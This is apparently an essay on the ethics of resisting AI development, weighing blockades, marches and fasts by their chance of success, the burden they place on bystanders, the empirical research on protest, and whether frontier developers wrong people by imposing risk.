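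Husak notes that victims outside philosophical examples nearly always have some hope of preventing harm, if only to somebody else later. He doubts that anyone would forbid a victim to scratch her attacker for a 1% chance of preventing harm. Protesters are in a similar position, since nobody can prove that a rally will achieve nothing. They usually need to know how small a chance of success is enough to justify a protest, given the burden it places on other people.

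### What carries over to protest

Uniacke's reason for the condition doesn't apply to the burdens that protesters choose to bear, because a campaign group doesn't conscript anyone. If 100 people risk arrest for a campaign that is unlikely to succeed, they give up their own time and perhaps their own clean records. The organisers do owe them an honest account of the odds, because recruits who were told that victory is close haven't really agreed to join a campaign that is unlikely to succeed.

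When protesters block an office building, they may hold up a courier, a cleaner on hourly pay and the staff of an unrelated firm upstairs, none of whom agreed to this. A government that takes its country into a hopeless war has at least some authority to make decisions for its citizens, but protest organisers have no such authority over these bystanders. The argument for a success condition therefore seems at least as strong for protest as for war, though a lost morning is far less serious than a death and should need much less justification.

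The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes between harming attackers and harming bystanders, a distinction that supports this. Attackers are "liable" to defensive harm, meaning that they have no right against it. Bystanders keep that right, so harming them needs a lesser-evil justification, which requires the good achieved to be much greater than the harm. Many people think that the bystanders are also owed compensation. An act with no chance of success has no good effects to weigh against the harm, so it can't be the lesser evil.

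The developers' own staff are a harder case. Some philosophers think that only blameworthy people are liable. Others think that anyone who knowingly takes a risk may be liable if it goes badly, even a careful driver whose car goes out of control. An engineer who honestly and reasonably believes that a model is safe would not be liable on the first view but might be on the second. Protesters who block the door can't determine whether each person who wants to come in is liable, so they shouldn't assume that everyone who works for an AI company is a fair target. Flanigan also argues, in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest*, that the rules of self-defence justify much less political violence than people who invoke them suppose.

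Statman distinguishes a condition that requires actual success from one that requires only a reasonable belief in it. Only the second is much use to protesters, who have to decide whether to act before they know the outcome. Whether a blockade was justified doesn't depend on whether it succeeded, since that can be a matter of luck. But the organisers' belief that it would succeed has to rest on evidence, such as the record of similar campaigns.

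### A blockade in numbers

A simple way to weigh a small chance of success against the burden on others is to multiply the chance by the size of the benefit, then compare the result, called the expected gain, with that burden.

Suppose a blockade of an AI company costs other people $2 million in lost work and delays, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing $100 billion in harm. The expected gain is $10 million, so the blockade passes the test. If the chance is only 1 in 100,000, the expected gain is $1 million and the blockade fails. The expected gain equals the cost when the chance is 1 in 50,000.

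The blockade could also backfire, for instance by discrediting a safety law that would otherwise have passed. Suppose there is a 1 in 50,000 chance of a backlash that causes a $100 billion loss. That subtracts another $2 million.

| Chance of averting the harm | Expected gain | Cost to others | Expected loss from backlash | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $2 million | not counted | +$8 million |
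| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million | +$6 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $2 million | not counted | −$1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million | −$3 million |

This calculation is closer to a proposal in Jeff McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* than to the test that just war theorists use. The proposal is to look for the best trade-off between the probability that a defence will work and the harm it is expected to cause. Just war theorists would probably reject the blockade in every row, because 1 in 10,000 is a very low chance. For protest, a trade-off seems more sensible than a fixed minimum chance of success. A fixed minimum would rule out even a five-minute delay for a slim chance of preventing a disaster, but would allow serious disruption for something trivial if protesters were likely to get it.

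An expected-value calculation is easy to abuse when the chance of success is tiny and the stakes are huge. It might justify a blockade if the chance is 1 in 10,000 but not if it is 1 in 100,000, and nobody can tell which figure is right. Measuring such a chance directly would require observing tens of thousands of similar blockades. An organiser who wants to go ahead can choose the convenient figure without lying, because so little evidence contradicts it.

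The stakes are just as easy to adjust. If the harm is valued at $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it is again worth $10 million, and the blockade passes the test after all. People who fear extinction can reasonably set the figure far higher, but then almost any act passes, including acts much worse than a blockade.

Campaigners may also overlook the small chance of disaster when they count the small chance of success. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally large backlash would cancel the entire expected gain in the example. Their opponents can use the same reasoning. A company could claim that the blockade has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying a medical discovery worth $100 billion, an expected cost of $10 million that the protesters left out. If neither side has any evidence, neither claim is stronger than the other.

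An estimate of expected benefit should also use the probability and value of the same aim. A blockade may well have a 50% chance of getting on the evening news, which is a respectable aim, but the organisers must then combine that probability with the value of the coverage, not the value of preventing a catastrophe.

A small chance of success can still be worth something. People sensibly buy fire insurance, but they can do so because insurers have records of many fires. A blockade has no such record, so its organisers should at least be able to explain whose mind or conduct it would change, why it would do so, and what has happened in similar cases. Because bystanders keep their rights, the expected benefit should also exceed the cost by a wide margin. One optimistic guess could account for all of the $8 million in the first row, even though that figure looks comfortable.

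The organisers should also compare the blockade with milder options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who can either kill her attacker, with a 90% chance of saving her own life, or break his arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary, but much less so if breaking his arm would work 70% of the time. Suppose that a march would cost others almost nothing and have a 1 in 12,500 chance of averting the $100 billion harm. Its expected gain would be $8 million. The blockade's expected gain is only $2 million higher, and it costs others $2 million, so the extra disruption brings no net benefit.

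### "My joining changes nothing"

An individual deciding whether to join faces a different problem. Even if a march of 10,000 people has a good chance of changing a law, it would have nearly the same chance with 9,999, so someone who would rather stay at home can say that joining would change nothing.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the best-known reply in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect the butcher's next order, but every 25th leads him to order another crate. If you don't know where you fall in the sequence, you have a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so on average your purchase causes one more to suffer. Marches could work in the same way. If politicians take more notice each time a crowd grows by 1,000, a newcomer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the next thousand and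 causing the whole increase in attention.

In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response*, Mark Budolfson (2019) objects that the average effect can be a very bad guide to the likely effect of one more person. In real supply chains, shops throw food away and suppliers hold stock, so a single purchase may not affect any farm. You may also know enough to be confident that you are nowhere near a threshold. If German politicians ignored every crowd below 100,000, a ninety-first person at PauseAI's Berlin rally would have had almost no chance of making a difference, far less than 1 in 100,000.

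This is a good objection to using Kagan's average automatically, but it doesn't show that joining is pointless, because a crowd's size isn't the only thing that matters. A newcomer to a group of 90 may bring a friend or organise the next rally, and early members have more opportunity to do this than people who join a crowd of thousands. These are claims about how a particular group grows, though, and they need evidence just as the blockade does.

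Another answer, from Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), is that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it doesn't tip the balance. In an example from Derek Parfit, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and each of a large number of people can pour a pint of water into a cart that will be shared among them. One pint, spread over so many men, makes no difference that any of them could notice, yet anyone who pours one in seems to be helping. Nefsky's explanation is that an act can help if, at the time, the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

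A treaty to pause AI could fail partly because too few people campaigned for it. If so, on Nefsky's account, someone who joins PauseAI can help to bring about the treaty, even if it would have passed or failed without them. They could not help if the treaty were already certain, or if no amount of campaigning could achieve it. This account seems to fit how people think about voting and volunteering better than Kagan's calculation does, but it gives only a modest reason to join. Someone could spend the same evening teaching a child to read and make an obvious difference, and Nefsky's account gives them no way to choose between the two.

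Whichever view is right, protesters have to apply it to the harm they do as well as the good. The fifty-first person in a blockade probably doesn't lengthen anyone's delay. But if she says she is helping to stop a catastrophe even though her presence makes no difference, she must accept that she is also helping to impose the delay. She should therefore ask whether the blockade as a whole is justified, and she can't excuse herself by pointing out that it would have happened without her.

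### Reasons that don't depend on winning

People also protest for reasons that have little to do with the odds of success. One is to bear witness, or openly declare that something is wrong. Flanigan uses this idea to solve Statman's puzzle, arguing that victims who fight back without hope are protesting, not defending their honour or anything else. Protest is a fitting response to a wrong, much as gratitude is a fitting response to kindness. People don't thank someone in order to achieve a result, and Flanigan thinks the same can be true of protest. Kimberly Ferzan's *Defending Honor and Beyond* had already suggested that this kind of resistance is better understood as expression than as defence.

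In *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Flanigan thinks that critics who ask only what a protest achieved are missing the point, because protests can be worthwhile even when they fail in important ways. Flanigan gives several examples. The White Rose group handed out anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and the Nazis killed its members. An unknown man stood in front of a line of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989. Bobby Sands died on hunger strike in a British prison, and his death did little to bring the conflict in Northern Ireland closer to an end.

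The examples are persuasive, but in all three the protesters themselves bore most of the burden. The examples don't show that a futile protest would be worthwhile if it cost strangers $2 million. Under Flanigan's own theory, a fitting protest must be proportionate to the wrong, express the objection adequately, and be aimed at the people responsible. A rally outside Anthropic meets the last requirement, but blocking a bridge full of commuters doesn't, unless the commuters share responsibility for what AI companies do. Protesters might answer that the message is meant for the company and the disruption to commuters is only a side effect. Even so, a good reason to send a message doesn't justify imposing the burden on other people.

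Requiring an adequate response also pushes protesters towards stronger action, because a polite leaflet may be too weak a response to a terrible wrong. How strong the response to AI development should be depends on how grave the developers' wrong is, which people dispute partly because they disagree about the danger. Husak defends futile resistance on the principle that good should not yield to evil, but he admits that the argument may have to change when the aggressor isn't to blame. Many AI developers sincerely believe that they are making the world better. If they are mistaken, they may still be doing wrong, but they are hardly the evil aggressors these theories usually assume.

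Refusing complicity is another reason to resist, and it doesn't depend on the chance of success. Helen Frowe, who developed Statman's view, describes futile resistance as partly "a refusal to be complicit". This is Thoreau's argument from conscience again, and it likewise has little force for people who have no part in AI development. An engineer who resigns from an AI company doesn't need to show that it will struggle to replace her, because her reason concerns her own actions. The argument doesn't support a blockade, since you can stop helping a company without stopping anyone else from entering its building.

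Self-respect is a third reason, and much of the best writing on it is about racial oppression. In 1834 Frederick Douglass, then enslaved, fought a notorious "slave breaker" called Edward Covey. Douglass had told Covey he would resist "come what might". Covey never beat him again, but Douglass couldn't have counted on that. The philosopher Bernard Boxill wrote in 1976 that people who protest the wrongs done to them express a self-respecting concern for themselves, and that they may also need to protest to be sure they still have their self-respect.

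Self-respect also gives people a reason to resist when a company puts their lives or livelihoods at risk without asking them, but this reason is milder than Douglass's, and it would be grotesque to equate the two. Hereth's objection to Statman also applies here, since staying at home out of fear, busyness or doubt doesn't mean that someone lacks self-respect.

Finally, a small protest can keep an option open. A group that meets every month, knows how to run a rally and has a list of phone numbers can act quickly if the public suddenly becomes interested. The two people at PauseAI's first British protest may have had little to do with the rush of sign-ups three years later, which was mostly due to the news, but the newcomers already had an organisation to join. Lang similarly argues that a country that gives in to an invasion now may find it much harder to resist later. This reason doesn't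 require today's protest to succeed, but it can't justify a longer campaign that would never have a chance of success.

These reasons are much better at justifying resistance that might fail than resistance that might backfire. You can keep your self-respect after a march that changes nothing. But if you had good evidence that the march would make a catastrophe more likely, it would be strange to march just to bear witness against that catastrophe. Flanigan raises a similar problem for philosophers who justify protest by some value it realises, since a protest might damage that value. Having expressed the right attitude towards a feared harm is also less of a comfort when the harm is larger.

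### Which acts need a reasonable chance

An act of resistance needs a reasonable chance of success to the extent that it burdens people who haven't agreed to the burden and have a right not to bear it. Signing a statement, resigning, selling shares and boycotting a chatbot don't impose that kind of burden, so they don't need a reasonable chance of success. A boycott may cost a company a lot of money, but the company has no right to its customers' business.

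Marches and rallies don't have to be likely to succeed to be justified, even though they hold up traffic and cost the police some overtime. The burden is small and spread over many people, who can all use the same right when they have a cause of their own. If people could march only when they were likely to win, the right to protest would belong mainly to causes that were already popular. Nearly every new movement looks hopeless at first, including some that later won.

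It is less clear whether a fast must be likely to succeed. The person who fasts outside Anthropic bears most of the harm, so strangers can't demand evidence that the fast will probably work, although friends and family might well ask for it. But a fast can also put pressure on other people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gandhi thought that hunger strikes were coercive and violent, whereas fasts of moral pressure could be persuasive and non-violent. Someone who threatens to starve unless a company gives in is trying to force a decision as well as express a moral objection, and should have some reason to think that the threat might work.

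Sit-ins and blockades need a reasonable chance of success, and a better one as the burden on others grows. A fair prospect of drawing attention to a neglected complaint may be enough for a two-hour sit-in in a lobby. Protesters who shut a shared building for a week should have good evidence that this will achieve something a march would not, and that it probably won't backfire. This requirement is the same whether or not the act is legal. The ambulance workers in Raz's example, though striking legally, would need a much better prospect of success than students who trespass in a lobby for an afternoon.

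## How likely is resistance to succeed, on the evidence?

Organisers who block a door should have evidence that it might work. Most research on protest concerns campaigns against governments, over causes such as civil rights or the climate, so organisers have to judge how much of it applies to AI. They also have to decide what counts as success, since news coverage may not change anyone's mind and a promise from a company may not slow AI development. Researchers know a fair amount about how protest affects attention and opinion, but very little about whether it can slow an industry down.

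### Toppling governments

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is mainly because far more people are willing to join a nonviolent campaign, and a large and varied crowd makes soldiers and officials more likely to change sides.

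Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Activists call this the 3.5% rule, but Chenoweth has since found exceptions and treats it as a rule of thumb. Success rates have also fallen. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and only 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010.

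These figures are a poor guide to AI protest. PauseAI wants a treaty, which is a smaller demand on a government than giving up power, so its odds could be better than a revolution's. But its campaign is also far smaller. Its largest rally drew around 1,000 people, while 3.5% of the United States population is about 12 million. AI protest also can't easily win the way revolutions do. A dictator falls when soldiers stop obeying, and the nearest equivalent at an AI company is its engineers, most of whom chose the work and are very well paid. Movements may also be more likely to stay peaceful when they face a weak or restrained regime, in which case peaceful methods explain only part of the higher success rate.

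### Opinions and votes

Studies of protest in democracies are closer to the case of AI, but the effect of protest is hard to isolate because people protest most when opinion is already moving their way. A big march before a new law may be a result of the same change in opinion that produced the law.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam and colleagues, uses rainfall to estimate the effect of protests. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. In some places rain kept people at home, for reasons unrelated to politics. Where it stayed dry, the rallies were larger, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. Each extra protester seems to have brought the Republicans well over one extra vote.

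The Tea Party's success is encouraging for campaigners who want legislation. But the movement, unlike opponents of AI, had a major party ready to adopt its demands. It was also unusually successful, so it is weak evidence of what a typical protest achieves.

In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons studied 14 movements between 2017 and 2022, on subjects from gun control to immigration. They tracked tweets, internet searches and survey answers before and after each one began. The protests led many people to look up the subject, but had almost no effect on what people thought or how they voted, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

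I would be wrong to call AI protest hopeless on this basis.

Americans had argued about guns and immigration for decades before those protests, whereas many people are still making up their minds about AI and may be easier to persuade. Still, the study includes both failures and successes, which makes it a better guide than the Tea Party to what an ordinary protest achieves.

Protest can also backfire. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 2%. Wasow also used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, and found that they probably moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5% and 7.9%.

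### Does disruption help or hurt?

Most AI protest is peaceful, so its organisers more urgently need to know how people react when peaceful protesters become a nuisance. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which participants saw accounts of protests by various movements, including animal rights and anti-abortion groups. Some protests were mild, and others used tactics such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. People supported a movement less when it used the more extreme tactics, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments they also became less supportive of the cause itself. The dilemma is that the same tactics are good at attracting attention.

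A disruptive group may nevertheless help its milder allies. When a more extreme group raises or lowers support for moderate groups in the same cause, researchers call it a radical flank effect. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this effect with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants liked a moderate group more when they also learned about a radical one, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. The effect came from radical tactics, not radical demands.

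If that holds for AI, Stop AI's blockades could win support for PauseAI, while its demand to destroy existing models would not do so on its own. But the experimenters made sure participants could tell the two groups apart. Someone who sees ten seconds of a blockade on the news may not know that Stop AI and PauseAI are different organisations, and may think less of both.

In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. Support for climate policies didn't detectably change. The survey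 had no comparison group unexposed to the protest, so other news that week might explain part of the result. The result also may not carry over to AI, because Friends of the Earth was a household name and no AI campaign group is.

These findings are compatible, because a blockade could reduce support for Stop AI and increase support for PauseAI without changing the chance of a treaty. All three studies measured what people told researchers, mostly within minutes or days, and none was about AI.

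### Pressure on companies

Protesters may not need public support if they can hurt a company directly. Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined this in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007), using newspaper reports of protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price around the protest with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. Protests typically lowered the price by between 0.4% and 1%. The drop was larger for protests about workers or consumers and for those that got more coverage, and smaller when the media had already written a lot about the company.

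AI developers are among the most heavily covered companies in the world, so King and Soule's results suggest that investors will learn little new from a rally. The method also can't measure the effect of the rally outside Anthropic on 19 November 2026, because the shares started trading that day and had no earlier prices to compare with. Even if a protest does lower the share price, the company may not change course, because investors who dislike the protest may want it to hire more guards rather than give in.

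Employees have had more success. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes Project Maven, a contract under which Google supplied AI to the American military. The contract became public in March 2018, and in April around 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

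Belfield attributes such successes to a shared culture and to bargaining power. In 2020, companies were competing for a small number of AI specialists, and newcomers with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so losing staff was expensive. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believes that help from AI explains much of the difference. If AI takes over more of the research, specialists may lose the leverage that worked at Google.

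Maven also shows that a successful protest can have limited effects. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. When Google staff later protested against Project Nimbus, a contract with the Israeli government, the company kept the contract. The contract's terms prevent Google from withdrawing its services, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*.

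### Forty-three disputes over AI

Pi and colleagues give the broadest account so far of what happens when people challenge AI systems. They studied 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of whoever built, used or regulated a system. They sorted the outcomes into four levels:

- **Individual:** someone gets compensation or a corrected decision.
- **System:** an institution repairs or abandons the system.
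- **Structural:** a law, policy or wider practice changes.
- **Minimal or unresolved:** little or nothing changes.

A single dispute can produce outcomes at several levels. In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, and the government both corrected the grades and withdrew the algorithm. Reaching one level doesn't guarantee reaching the next, and the order can vary. For example, Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' access to its chats before anyone had won a lawsuit against it.

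The students won within the year, as did challengers in three other disputes. In all four, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to a particular decision, and the institution had a cheap alternative. By contrast, plaintiffs who sued over the formula Idaho used to set disabled people's care budgets secured a replacement in 2017, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it by 2026.

Campaigns tended to stall when the harm lay in the future and the demand threatened something central to the institution they targeted. The Pause Letter of 2023, for example, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It attracted enormous publicity, but the companies carried on. PauseAI and Stop AI face the same two obstacles. The harm may be becoming less remote, since AI agents have now hacked real companies, but the groups' demands threaten AI companies'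 central work as much as ever.

These 43 disputes can't be used to estimate a success rate, because Pi and colleagues chose them for variety and relied on public records, which cover famous disputes better than quiet ones. One of their main sources was a study of algorithms that institutions had abandoned, so the collection probably contains more victories than a random sample would. The collection does offer a plausible account of why some campaigns win, and by that account a campaign for a permanent global ban is among the least likely to succeed.

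### Data centres

Local campaigns against data centres have advantages that the Pause Letter lacked. The centres' noise and water use are easy to describe, and a council can usually refuse planning permission.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups had more than doubled since the end of 2025, and there were groups in 49 states. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one.

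*AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) cites a different firm, Relae, which counted only projects that community pushback had stopped altogether.

| Quarter of 2026 | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Value |
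|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| Second | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Third | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's count of 16 leaves out delays, so the drop doesn't mean that opposition collapsed. Its count of cancellations more than doubled from seven a year earlier. But the two Data Center Watch figures are comparable, and between them the number of projects fell by about 40% and their value by almost half. Data Center Watch called the first quarter a structural shift rather than a spike. One later quarter is too little to settle that, but it is a reason for caution.

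Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 cancelled projects, seven by refusing permission and four through zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five. The withdrawals are the hardest to interpret, because a developer may have run out of money or failed to secure enough electricity, even if it blamed local opposition.

None of the counts includes projects that went ahead despite opposition, so they don't give the odds for a new campaign either, but they do show that local resistance succeeds fairly often. A cancellation is a complete success for residents who want to keep a gas-powered data centre away from their homes, but it helps someone who wants to slow AI down only if the company doesn't build the same thing elsewhere. Enough cancellations could still raise costs and create a shortage of computing power, but the total dollar value of blocked projects doesn't measure this.

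### Did protest delay Anthropic's next model?

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the rally at Anthropic's headquarters, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. The timing could understandably lead a campaigner to think the rally and the delay were connected.

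Amodei gave other reasons for the pause. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) than it had at the time. The pause was "primarily" to improve alignment and to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no safety or security incident had prompted it. He didn't mention protesters, and he repeated that pausing AI development altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

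Companies rarely credit protesters, so his silence about them proves little. The timing is a stronger reason to doubt that the rally caused the decision. He said only that the decision was recent, and since training was due to start in November, Anthropic may have made it before the rally. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months.

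Anthropic also faced plenty of other pressure. METR had just reported on how fast Anthropic was moving, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

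The chance that the rally caused the delay depends heavily on how likely a delay was without it, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose other pressures gave Anthropic a 20% chance of announcing a delay in those eleven days, and the rally, if it had any influence, raised this to 30%. Someone who first thought it 10% likely that the rally had influence should now think it about 14% likely. Even if it did, two out of three such delays would have happened anyway, so the chance that the rally caused this one is only about 5%. With the same 10% starting estimate, if an influential rally instead raised the chance of a delay from 2% to 12%, the chance that it caused the delay would be about 33%. Anthropic's earlier moves make the first set of figures look closer to the truth.

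Better evidence would change this. Minutes or emails could show that Anthropic decided after 19 November and that its leaders discussed the protest. Staff could testify that the rally changed what they were willing to work on, which is plausible because KQED reports that a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was among the protesters. Over several years, researchers could check whether companies that face protests delay their models more often than similar companies that don't.

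Even if resistance caused the delay, the effect might be small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this is slightly too low. If there is a 5% chance that resistance pushed back those capabilities by two and a half days, the expected delay is about three hours.

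Amodei's other announcement was closer to what the protesters had asked for. He proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and said that Anthropic would try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that even 14 days, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Nolan presents the waiting period as a response to critics of recursive self-improvement, who include the protesters but also many researchers with better access to Amodei. If protest affected Anthropic that month, it more likely influenced the waiting period than the six-week delay.

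Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reports, so investors didn't seem to mind. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but companies might find small safety concessions less expensive than they fear. They might equally be offering only small concessions because these cost them little.

### Technologies that the public did restrain

Public opposition has held back whole technologies before. In 1971, after a campaign over noise and cost, the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, and two years later the government banned civil supersonic flight over land. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf but never switched it on, because 50.5% of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, after decades of protest. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops for several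 years around 2000, and its farmers still grow very few.

Other factors helped the opposition in these cases. Supersonic airliners were expensive to run, and nuclear power stations often cost far more than planned. People could also manage without these technologies, since they could take slower planes and eat ordinary maize. The list also leaves out movements that failed, such as the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

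AI has some of the same weak points. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But businesses and consumers already rely on AI, so they would lose more by giving it up than by giving up an airliner that few had ever flown in.

The larger difference is that all these victories were local or national. France kept its reactors, and American farmers planted modified crops while Europe refused them. A victory at home was still enough for an Austrian who feared an accident at Zwentendorf, or a Kansan who wanted to sleep without sonic booms. But the limit matters very much to someone who fears extinction from AI, because a dangerous model that a company can't build in California may be just as dangerous if it is built elsewhere. The relevant precedents for that person are international agreements, which depend on governments as well as protesters.

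### What are the odds?

The odds depend mostly on what a campaign wants. A local group fighting a data centre has a realistic chance, especially if its council hasn't yet given permission. Employees who object to one contract have won before, though their bargaining power may be fading. A rally can probably attract attention, but on the American evidence it usually won't change opinions. Disruption may help a campaign's moderate allies or hurt the cause, and nobody has enough evidence about AI protest to say which is more likely.

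Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* contains the closest thing to an estimate of whether resistance could cause a long delay to AI development as a whole. A panel of forecasters put the chance that deliberate slowing by governments or companies will delay TED-AI, which is AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work, by a year or more at 19%. That figure covers slowing for any reason, including accidents, lobbying and the companies' own fears. The chance that protest is decisive must be smaller, perhaps much smaller, unless protesters can cause a long delay by another route, such as a shortage of data centres.

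An estimate of a few per cent for the whole movement's chance of success is defensible, as is one several times higher or lower. How much a single blockade contributes to that chance is harder still to estimate. In the earlier example, the blockade passed the test at 1 in 10,000 and failed it at 1 in 100,000, and no study of protest can be precise enough to distinguish between the two.

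## Can resistance be justified if the feared harm may never come?

Even a campaign with a good chance of slowing AI might be slowing something harmless. This is a problem for protesters who follow Rawls, because *A Theory of Justice* (1971) limits civil disobedience to "substantial and clear injustice". He had in mind violations of basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote, and blatant denials of equal opportunity. Economic injustice can be just as real, but reasonable people disagree about the theories and statistics needed to judge whether, for example, a tax law is unfair to the poor. Rawls therefore thought protesters should normally leave it to ordinary politics.

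People disagree even more about whether AI will kill everyone, so a blockade that relies on that claim alone would probably fail Rawls's test. He had good reason to be cautious, since many people fear disasters that never come. In January 2021, about 50 people protested against Covid vaccines at Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles, and the mass vaccination site there shut its gates for about an hour. If a sincere fear of disaster were enough to justify a blockade, those protesters would have been justified in blocking the site.

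AI protesters can avoid part of this difficulty by objecting to the risk rather than the disaster. The disaster may never happen, but if the risk is real, companies are imposing it on people now.

### Is it wrong to endanger people if nothing happens?

A drunk driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody has still done something wrong, and many people would say he wronged the children. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), the philosopher David McCarthy argues that people have a right not to have others impose risks of harm on them, as well as a right not to suffer the harm. John Oberdiek's explanation, in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), is that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy. If someone buries a landmine in a park, you can no longer walk there safely, even if you never step on it.

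Applied to AI, the argument is roughly:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent or some other adequate justification.
2. Frontier developers are exposing everyone to such a risk.
3. Most people haven't consented, and the developers have no other adequate justification.
4. So the developers are wronging people already, even if no catastrophe ever comes.

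A critic could reply that if frontier models were never going to escape anyone's control, the developers took away no safe option and people were merely frightened. But someone who points a gun at you and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded has wronged you even if it turns out to be empty, because the wrong depends on the evidence the person had at the time. Protesters therefore still need evidence for the second premise, but they only have to show that a reasonable person would take the danger seriously, not that the catastrophe will happen.

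### Driving, medicine and fair shares

A right not to be put at risk seems to forbid almost everything. A careful driver may still kill a cyclist, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics helps to breed resistant bacteria that may kill a stranger. Limiting the right to large risks would require a cut-off, and the encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* points out that nobody has found a credible one. Any cut-off would also allow a thousand people to each impose a risk just below it on the same victim.

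The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts a right not to be exposed to risk but thinks other considerations can override it. He thinks people may expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. You endanger other people when you drive, and they endanger you, but everyone can travel, and people who don't drive still get deliveries and ambulances. Patients usually agree to their treatment, and the stranger threatened by resistant bacteria may need antibiotics one day too.

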